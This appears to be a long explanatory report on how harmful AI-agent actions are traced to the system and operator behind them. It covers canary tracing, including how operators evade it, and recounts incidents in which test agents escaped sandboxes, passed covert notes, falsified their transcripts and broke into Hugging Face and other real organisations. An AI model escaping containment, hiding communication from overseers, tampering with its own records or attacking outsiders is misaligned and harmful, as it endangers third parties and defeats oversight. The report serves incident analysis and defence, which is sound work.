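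The proposal connects the two sets of records with a canary, a distinctive signal placed where the agent will read it. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim. The protocol has four steps:

1. **Plant the canary.** The authority works out what the agent reads and puts the signal there.
2. **Ask the vendors.** It notes when the agent read the signal, then sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
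3. **Search the logs.** Each vendor looks for the canary in the model inputs from that window.
4. **Return the matches.** The vendor ranks the matching sessions. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the result to the authority for investigation.

A canary is easiest to plant when the agent accepts messages. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. For instance, an agent working through a company's staff list will probably reach the next name soon. The authority can plant a file there that sends an alert when something opens it, which also shows when it was opened. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

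#### Exact strings

A lexical canary is an exact sequence of characters, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in Chocron and colleagues' example. Suppose an agent is harassing a shop's customer. The authority takes over the customer's side of the conversation and writes, "I'm asking about return RMA-7T4Q19." To answer, the agent normally has to include that message in its next model call. If it read the message at 14:03:20, the authority might ask vendors to search their calls from 14:01:20 to 14:05:20 for the code, and the call that contains it will be linked to an account.

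An accidental match is very unlikely. Six characters, each a letter or digit, allow 36⁶ combinations, or about 2.2 billion. Even if a million other sessions in those four minutes each contained a random code of the same form, the chance of any match would be about 1 in 2,200.

Any long passage that is unique within the time window can also serve as a lexical canary, even if nobody planted it. Vendors could in principle have searched for Shambaugh's comment rejecting the code, since the agent evidently read it. But the comment was public, and other people may have given it to their own AI tools, so vendors would have had to focus on the period just before the agent replied.

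#### Meaning and style

Exact strings are easily altered or lost. Speech recognition can transcribe a code incorrectly, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model. An operator who wants to avoid detection can automatically rewrite all incoming text.

A semantic canary is a property that survives rewording, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a web page. The vendor detects it with a classifier, either from the text or from the model's internal activity. One property is rarely distinctive, because many callers are angry. The authority therefore draws up a list of *n* properties, secretly picks *k* of them and works them into what the agent reads. If *K* is the secret set and *F* is the set of properties the classifier finds in a session, the vendor reports a match when

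|*F* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*

That is, at least *m* of the secret properties must appear. A list of 30 properties offers 142,506 different sets of five.

The operator may know the whole list but not which properties the authority picked. To be safe, the operator must then rewrite many properties in every message or discard any message that has too many of them. Chocron and colleagues choose properties the agent needs for its task, so that removing them makes the agent less useful.

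### How well canaries worked in tests

Chocron and colleagues tested three settings:

- **Conversations:** They generated 200,000 synthetic conversations of 12 turns each with a small language model and used about 180,000 of them to measure false matches.
- **Web pages:** They planted canaries in a sample of 10,000 real pages and measured false matches on about 200,000 others.
- **Hacking:** They built an agent on the model Qwen 3.5-9B and gave it 15 security challenges, with up to 20 turns for each attempt. They measured false matches on 150 unmarked sessions.

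Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when they reached the model. The search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server response. Canaries in visible text and filenames were more likely to survive filtering and reach the model than those in hidden fields and metadata. Even when a language model first extracted a web page's content, the best-placed visible canaries got through more than 60% of the time.

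Semantic canaries were harder to remove but less precise. The table gives results with five planted properties.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

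In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of properties and changes each one found in the text. This worked best in conversations, where each property appears in only a few places. A web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and body text, so some signs of it usually survive.

Even the low false-match rates in the table would produce many false leads in a large search. If 100,000 conversations were active during the search window, a rate of 1.5% would flag about 1,500 unrelated conversations along with the right one. Planting nine properties and requiring six to match cut the rate to 0.20%, but that would still flag about 200 unrelated conversations, and the search found only 79% of marked conversations.

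A second conversation with a new secret set would narrow the list. If false matches were independent, fewer than one of those 200 would be expected to match again, while the right account would match both times in about 62% of cases. But an account whose normal traffic resembles the planted content could match repeatedly, so false matches may not be independent. A semantic match is a reason to examine an account, but on its own would be poor grounds for suspending it.

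The detection rates for web pages and hacking may also be too high, because the marked examples in those tests were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more text. The researchers did not compare examples of equal length.

#### The price of evasion

Evading semantic canaries damaged the content the agent needed. With nine properties in each conversation, targeted rewriting reduced detection from 100% to 84.7%, but it also more than doubled message length and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. Losing that many numbers would make it hard for a scammer's agent to discuss a payment.

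The hacking agent solved 46% of its challenges without canaries, 39% with six properties planted, and 17% when the operator also tried to remove the canaries by rewriting. Planting the canaries therefore seems to have made the challenges somewhat harder even without the rewriting.

An operator who also knows *k* and *m* can discard every input that contains at least *m* of the listed properties. This defeats the search, but it also discards many ordinary inputs, because they contain many of the same properties. In the hacking test, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of 28 properties in an unmarked session. An operator who discarded every session with seven or more would lose 42.7% of the unmarked ones. The equivalent losses were 45.9% of web pages and 84% of conversations. Someone sending millions of scam messages might accept that, but it would severely hinder an agent pursuing one particular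 victim.

#### Search cost

Searching is feasible because the vendor checks only the sessions active in the window, so the work depends on how busy the service was then rather than on the size of the whole log. Vendors already store inputs as tokens, and comparing tokens was about twice as fast as comparing characters. Semantic searches take more computation because a classifier must score every active session. The vendor must also keep the classifier's inputs long enough for a request to arrive. Chocron and colleagues did not test the protocol on a vendor's production service.

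### Where canary tracing fails

The method cannot find an agent whose operator runs the model on their own hardware. Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw agents use a mixture of commercial and open-source models. MJ Rathbun's operator mentioned several providers, which suggests that at least some of the agent's calls went through vendors.

If so, a canary might have worked during the week after the article. The agent checked GitHub regularly for mentions of its name, so a reply containing a unique code would probably have reached its model. Switching providers would have forced the authority to ask more vendors, but one match would have been enough to find an account. After the agent shut down, it could not read a new canary, so vendors could only have searched for text it had already read, and only if they still retained it.

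Finding the account may also not reveal who operated the agent. A canary could produce a false name if it led to a fraudulent account, like those Anthropic accused its Chinese competitors of using. If the operator reached the model through an intermediary, as with the image apps built on another company's model, someone would also have to search the intermediary's records.

Vendors would also have to agree to take part. The protocol assumes that they accept only authorised requests, keep them secret from the operator and search honestly. A vendor has some reason to help, since it may want to remove abusive customers, but it may be reluctant to confirm that its model helped cause harm.

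Privacy is also a concern. The vendor runs the search itself, so the authority doesn't see unrelated conversations, and ordinary users don't have to register their agents. But a search for accounts that read a certain text could identify a journalist who gave a leaked document to an AI assistant. Chocron and colleagues would limit the number of requests, record each one for audit and have someone review a match before anyone acts on it. How well those safeguards work would depend heavily on who counts as an authority.

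### Agent identifiers and signed records

Canaries are useful when nobody has labelled the agent in advance. Shambaugh argues for rules requiring labels, so that people could identify an agent and trace it to its owner.

An agent identifier is a credential that an agent presents when it contacts a website or another agent. An issuer keeps a private record linking the credential to an operator, so the website can report a harmful action to the issuer without learning the operator's name. MJ Rathbun had a consistent name on GitHub, but no public record linked it to a person. Moltbook required only an unverified account on X, and OpenClaw required no registration.

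A signed action record preserves what the agent did. Its software writes down each action with the time and signs the entry with a private key. To make deletions visible, it can also include a hash of the previous entry:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new entry and *H* is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. This reveals the change only if someone else holds a copy of a later hash, because an operator who controls the whole record can rewrite it from the beginning and sign it again.

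| Method | What it can establish | What it requires | How an operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which registered operator the agent belongs to | An issuer that checks identities, and sites that ask for the credential | Register under a false name, steal a credential or use sites that don't ask |
| Signed action record | What the agent did and in what order | Recording before the harm, and an outside copy of the hashes | Leave actions out or enter false ones from the start |
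| Canary | Which vendor account made a model call | A vendor with logs, and an agent that reads the signal | Run the model privately or filter what it reads |

Identifiers and signed records would work best with careless operators, who don't plan to hide. MJ Rathbun's operator was one of these, if their account is true. An identifier could have led Shambaugh to someone able to stop the agent on the first day, and a signed record of changes to SOUL.md could have shown when the combative lines appeared. The record would not necessarily have shown who wrote them, since the operator and the agent might both have had access to the signing key.

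Malicious operators would avoid both methods where they could. Websites could refuse agents that lack a credential, but an agent that uses an ordinary browser and an account that looks like a human's may be hard to tell from a person.

### What different levels of access reveal

What an investigator can establish depends heavily on which parts of a system they can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which a financial adviser's AI assistant recommends a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a false document in its database, a malicious instruction in something it read, a model update or weak controls on payments.

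The company that supplied the model has full ("white-box") access. It can examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data, and test whether poisoned examples caused the recommendations. The advice firm has partial ("grey-box") access. It can read the prompts, logs, stored documents and payment records, then rerun parts of the incident, but it cannot inspect the model itself. An outside regulator has no internal access ("black-box") and sees only inputs, outputs and times. The regulator can ask the assistant new questions or build a substitute model that imitates it, but the supplier may have changed the model since the incident without announcing it.

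In practice, investigators often have access to only some of the evidence. A supplier may have the model's weights but not the firm's database, so it could rule out poisoned training and still miss a false document in the database.

Shambaugh could measure the agent's timing on GitHub and compare writing styles, but he could not see its model calls or the operator's messages. Readers of his blog reported that people had filled the agent's pages with a string that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. An agent running on one of those models might have stopped after reading it. But the operator was switching models and nobody outside knew what the agent had read, so the agent's continued activity did not rule out an Anthropic model.

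Access to the operator's server would have been far more informative. Message histories, edits to SOUL.md and records of model calls could have shown which model wrote the article and whether anyone had asked for it. With full access to the model alone, an investigator could have tested how often it wrote hostile articles when given that personality file, but could not have learned what the operator typed on the night of 10 February.

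Some evidence disappears without anyone deleting it, because the text assembled for a single model call and the model's internal calculations may exist only briefly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. In the Rathbun case, the most useful evidence was probably on a server that the operator deleted within ten days of the article.

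### Finding the fault within a group of agents

Identifying the operator may still leave open which agent caused the harm. For example, an operator might use one agent to read supplier emails, another to plan payments and a third to send them. If the first agent reports a new account number from a fraudulent email and the planner accepts it, the third agent transfers the money. The payment log points to the third agent, although it followed its instructions correctly. The first agent may have failed to recognise the fraud, or the planner may have failed to check the number.

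Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could use the logs of failed tasks to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have let the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in only 14.2%.

Those results are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so current ones may do better. The task is also hard for people, because identifying the decisive step requires working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In the payment example, correcting either the first agent's report or the planner's decision would have prevented the loss. Choosing the earliest error gives a consistent answer, but a company deciding what to fix might reasonably start with the planner, which could have stopped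 the payment whatever the email contained.

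## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, hosted them and run the agents, so it held the kind of records that nobody could obtain in the MJ Rathbun case. Even so, it did not recognise the agents as its own until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

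The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI says in its technical report, published in August, that the test environment should have kept the agents off the internet. They got out through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They expected to find material on Hugging Face that would help them pass. Using leaked user credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

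### What each company knew

Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own monitoring and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had concluded that an autonomous agent system ran the whole attack, which involved thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but it did not know which model the agents used or who had deployed them.

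Hugging Face's guesses were partly right. It thought the agent software was based on a tool for security research, which was close. It also suggested that the model was either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had never released. Comparing the attack with the behaviour of public models would probably not have identified the model, just as a voice classifier cannot identify a generator that was not in its training data.

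Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face says it used this model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work would usually take days.

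| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | First attacker action that it later recovered | Agents run code in another company's cloud sandbox |
| 11 to 13 | Agents inside its production systems until it shuts them out | Does not notice |
| 16 | Discloses the attack, source unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 | | Receives an internal alert about Artifactory |
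| 20 | Confirms that the two investigations overlap | Links its agents to the attack |
| 21 | | Discloses its part publicly |

Published dates for the incident differ slightly. Hugging Face's reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 to 13 July. Both can be right because the longer period includes preparation elsewhere. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to separate the four-and-a-half-day campaign from the two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Willison (2026) worked from a conference talk and lists OpenAI's first contact under 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, but the technical report gives 17 July.

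### How the companies made the match

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37. They also found that an earlier run had stored a file on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The file led them to a single account there, where the agents had been keeping credentials and attack code.

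On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

The credentials alone would have been modest evidence, because the agents had found many Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public web, where a second attacker could have found them too. OpenAI says only that the overlap made a shared incident possible. The hostname was more specific because it belonged to an internal server, although an attacker could in theory have planted it. An unrelated attacker was very unlikely to have used the same outside account as well. Together, the shared details helped trace the activity as a canary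 would, although they weren't created for that purpose.

OpenAI does not give the time of the match, which came between 12 and 36 hours after the alert. The match identified the system and the operator together, because OpenAI was responsible for both.

The alert was partly due to luck. It came six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face, and it concerned their attempts to take over OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had done nothing wrong after losing access, OpenAI might not have started looking when it did, and the next step would have been up to Hugging Face or the police.

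### What Hugging Face could have worked out

Hugging Face may have seen OpenAI's hostname before it published its disclosure, but when it found the name is not public. The hostname would have been ambiguous evidence even if found early, because attackers often work through servers they have broken into. The Organization 1 account belonged to an ordinary user whose credential had leaked. The agents had also taken over a sandbox that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. An investigator who blamed the owner of the account or the sandbox would have accused another victim.

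According to Dubach, Hugging Face revised its account of outside parties on 30 July, clarifying that ExploitGym's maintainers had not taken part in OpenAI's tests and that an unknown third party had set up the hijacked sandbox. In the robocall case, New Hampshire's investigators had also named an intermediary first.

The agents' targets were a better clue. Hugging Face identified five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with benchmark challenges and solutions. Most criminals have little use for the answers to an AI test, so this suggested that someone running such a test was responsible. Many laboratories and universities run these tests, however, so the clue did not identify OpenAI in particular.

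On 10 July, the day before the break-in, Hugging Face turned away some agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If Hugging Face kept records of those connections, it could have compared them with the later activity, which might have given it a more direct trace. But OpenAI was a customer, so its servers had ordinary reasons to connect, and the agents then routed much of the attack through the Modal sandbox.

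In hindsight, the clearest missed opportunity came on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI describes no exchange of technical details until the 20th. If Hugging Face already had the hostname and had shared it, OpenAI could have recognised it immediately and saved up to three days. But at the time, OpenAI was a customer worried about its data, and companies have good reasons not to share evidence with everyone who asks during an investigation.

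### The warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI was better placed to suspect its own agents, because they had been misusing Artifactory for at least two months. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI executives spoke publicly for the first time about how the attack happened. The technical report adds dates and describes how staff responded.

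| Date | What the agents did | What staff did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed | No response reported |
| 12 and 13 May | Some left notes for one another on Artifactory, and one used a leaked Hugging Face credential | No response reported |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through Artifactory, while others wrote files to Hugging Face and built a relay there | An internal team noticed some of the notes and forbidden internet use |
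| 26 and 27 June | Some gained administrator control of Artifactory and scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy activity made Artifactory unavailable | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |

After the June alert, staff worked out within about a day that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The attribution was correct, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

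OpenAI now acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Part of that judgement does not depend on hindsight, because staff knew before the break-in that agents under test had been communicating without permission and had attacked internal systems. They could not have known that the agents would find a new flaw in the rebuilt server or choose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI had also fixed the flaws it knew about and reported one to Artifactory's developer, so it had some reason to think the problem was under control.

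Knowledge of the problem was uneven within OpenAI. The company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. This may help explain why OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face was only a customer's enquiry. Hugging Face had just described a swarm of agents that apparently used security-research software. Anyone at OpenAI who knew about both that description and the Artifactory compromise could have searched the company's outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face.

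OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That monitoring uses AI to read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what the attack looked like, and does not say how many false alarms the same settings would produce. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, which did not happen in June. Under the new procedure, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

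### The accounts used on 13 May

In September, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found earlier activity than OpenAI had described. Reuters reported on 16 September that the company's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May (carried by CNA as *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). Wiedermann-Moeller does not appear to have published his own account of the evidence, so the details come from press reports.

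A Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), gives the fullest version. Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents compromised two user accounts on 13 May and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers thought the agents were looking for a way into the servers, but found no evidence that they had found one. He and OpenAI say they have found no sign that this was part of the July attack.

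An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had disclosed the 13 May incident in its August report and had privately told Hugging Face about the related activity. The August report does describe one agent that used one exposed credential on 13 May to look for a missing file, but it mentions neither a second account nor malformed files. Its table of events dates the earliest confirmed file written to any outside platform to 26 May. If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, the correct date is 13 May.

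Two outside experts found his interpretation credible. Pixel Magazine's *Agentes da OpenAI sondaram a Hugging Face em maio, dizem investigadores* (2026) reports that Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne thought the activity matched what was already known about OpenAI's agents. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called it a clear warning sign that could have prevented the July attack.

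Wiedermann-Moeller also believes that OpenAI could have stopped the later attack if it had noticed this behaviour in May. That is possible, but the June alert is a reason for doubt, because OpenAI noticed similar behaviour then and let the test continue. Noticing the hijacked accounts might still have made a difference if it had persuaded staff that outsiders were at risk, since the signs they are known to have noticed before July mostly concerned OpenAI's own systems.

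### How the starting date changes the delay

The attribution delay in this case can be anything from one day to ten weeks, depending on when the count begins.

| Starting point | Date | Days to private attribution (20 July) | Days to public attribution (21 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reported misuse of Hugging Face accounts | 13 May | 68 | 69 |
| First write to Hugging Face in OpenAI's table | 26 May | 55 | 56 |
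| First recovered action of the July campaign | 9 July | 11 | 12 |
| First data taken from a Hugging Face production worker | 11 July | 9 | 10 |
| Hugging Face shuts the agents out | 13 July | 7 | 8 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI's internal alert | 19 July | 1 | 2 |

Attribution time for the July attack is best counted from 9 July, when agents ran code in the Modal customer's sandbox. This harmed an outsider and began the episode that led to Hugging Face. Counted from that date, private attribution of both the system and the operator took 11 days, and public attribution took 12. For the harm to Hugging Face alone, it is reasonable to count from 11 July, which makes both figures two days shorter.

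Measuring the delay from May would combine separate episodes. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity with the July attack, and nobody has connected the 13 May activity with it either. The 13 May probing, which Wiedermann-Moeller found, became public on 16 September, 126 days later. That is more than ten times the delay for the July attack. Nobody is known to have noticed the probing at the time, whereas the July agents set off alarms at both companies.

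OpenAI's responders were quick after the alert of 19 July. Measured from that alert, the delay was one or two days, but this excludes the previous ten days, when the agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI did not notice.

### What METR and Redwood found in the logs

Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents had done, but OpenAI held the records that showed why. In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). OpenAI instead gave three researchers access to them: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August.

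They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, for about 5%.

The transcripts made it possible to trace actions to individual agents, rather than only to a company or a model. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and early the next morning it found how to use a malicious dataset to read files from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran commands on one of the workers and became a coordinator of the attack. To check how complete their evidence was, the researchers picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the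 transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

They could also largely determine whether a human ordered the attack, which remains unknown in the MJ Rathbun case. The instructions in ExploitGym told each agent to use only one specified flaw, and other agents assigned the attack on Hugging Face.

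The agents' motive is less settled. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that they already knew how to calculate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR's explanation has more direct support because it comes from the agents' reasoning at the time, though METR used AI tools to read much of it.

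#### The limits of their remit

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, so the researchers did not examine the May activity, the alert of 19 July or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. METR says that the text notes every removal important to the conclusions.

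METR can support the finding that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but it did not check when OpenAI noticed them or linked them to the attack. The dates needed to measure the delay therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's word. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* reports that early public accounts disagreed about how quickly OpenAI had identified its agents. It also relays a Reuters report that Hugging Face had contained the attack and contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised its part. That order agrees with the technical report. More evidence may emerge, since 凤凰网 reports that 15 state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident.

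The logs had weaknesses too. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had reset. Agents had gained control of the systems that ran the message board a day before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so they could have altered its contents. METR thinks this is unlikely but could not rule it out.

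Some agents had falsified their own records by replacing part of the software that executed their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command to print "REAL" but recorded the output as "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found signs of this in about 7% of transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

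OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. OpenAI may mean that agents could not edit a log after the system had saved it. An accurate log of a false reply would still mislead an investigator who believed the reply.

The researchers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no specific case of the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

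### The trail left in public

The agents also left evidence where anyone could have found it. At first they could load web pages but not send data, so they used a link-shortening service to store pieces of code in almost a million web addresses. Each link held one piece and the address of the next link. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, explains how a group of outside investigators reassembled the pieces.

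Three of the investigators worked at Parse, a startup. On 11 September they learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. While looking into that, they found a public scan of about a dozen short links. When decoded in order, the links formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain of links referred to OpenAI's Artifactory server. The group then searched millions of links and recovered more than 80,000 pieces of attack code.

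They told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI three days later. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found in July and said it had already revoked the credentials. It had known about the agents' use of link shorteners but not about this list of addresses, which had stayed online for more than two months.

In principle, an outsider could have used this trail to connect the two companies without help from either. The group took ten days to go from its first lead to notifying Hugging Face. At that pace, someone who started on 16 July would have finished on 26 July, five days after OpenAI's disclosure. The September investigators also knew from the start that OpenAI was responsible. Without that knowledge, an investigator in July might have taken a reference to OpenAI's Artifactory server as a sign that the same attacker had broken into OpenAI.

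## Incidents found by searching old logs

Hugging Face knew about a break-in to its systems a week before anyone could tell it who was responsible. Later the same month, Anthropic discovered a set of intrusions in which the operator identified itself before the victims knew anything had happened.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

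Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings on 30 July. In August it found a fourth intrusion, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

### The four intrusions

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security-testing firm, had built the test environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

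In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into the intended target, found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs, extracting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Its target was the fictional company, but 15 real systems installed the package. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model then used to enter that company's live database.

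The third incident involved an unreleased research model whose target machine shut down partway through the test. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. Anthropic says the model then tried to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration prevented it, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

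### How long each one went unidentified

Anthropic gives only approximate dates for the intrusions, so the delays are given as ranges. The April incident was probably the one involving Opus 4.7, the oldest of the first three models. The research model's written reasoning includes doubts about whether the date was really June 2026, which suggests it ran that month. The Mythos 5 incident could have happened any time from April to 23 July, when Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests.

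| Model | Date of intrusion | Days until Anthropic identified it | Days until Anthropic sent notice | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | 182 to 251 | 182 to 251 | 221 to 251 |
| Opus 4.7 | Probably April | 85 to 114 | 88 to 117 | 91 to 120 |
| Research model | Probably June | 24 to 53 | 27 to 56 | 30 to 59 |
| Mythos 5 | April to 23 July | 1 to 114 | 4 to 117 | 7 to 120 |

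The ranges for the January incident are wide partly because Anthropic does not say when it recognised the intrusion or told the victim. It found the missed transcripts in August and made the incident public on 9 September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

In the table, identification means private attribution of both the system and the operator, since Anthropic had chosen the model and run the test. If the April date is right for Opus 4.7, the evidence went unnoticed in Anthropic's own records for at least 85 days. Staff found it about a day after they started looking.

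For the two organisations that had noticed nothing, attribution came three days before detection. Measuring their delay from detection would give a negative number and leave out the weeks or months when nobody was investigating.

The PyPI package is an exception, because PyPI's automated security systems detected and removed it within an hour. But removing a malicious package doesn't require knowing who wrote it, and PyPI apparently didn't learn who had written this one until Anthropic got in touch.

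#### Explaining the attacks took longer

Anthropic's account of the cause changed after it identified the models. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. It now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

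The revision rests partly on an experiment in which staff replayed the Mythos 5 run from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The rate at which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. The reasons a model writes in a transcript may not explain why it acted, although the transcript is good evidence of what it did.

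### Why nobody had seen them

Anthropic already had the transcripts but had not read most of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the sample size. A random 10% sample would have had a 10% chance of including a given incident confined to one run, and a 34% chance of including at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs.

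The intrusions came late in very long runs, so a reviewer who skimmed the opening of the right transcript would have seen an ordinary test. Opus 4.7 worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company, and in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took fewer than 300 more actions after that. Mythos 5 published its package after roughly 1,400 actions.

Ordinary tests of this kind also consist of attacks, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that existing monitoring tools flag most of what the models are supposed to do. It also reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other runs would still produce about 1,410 false alarms.

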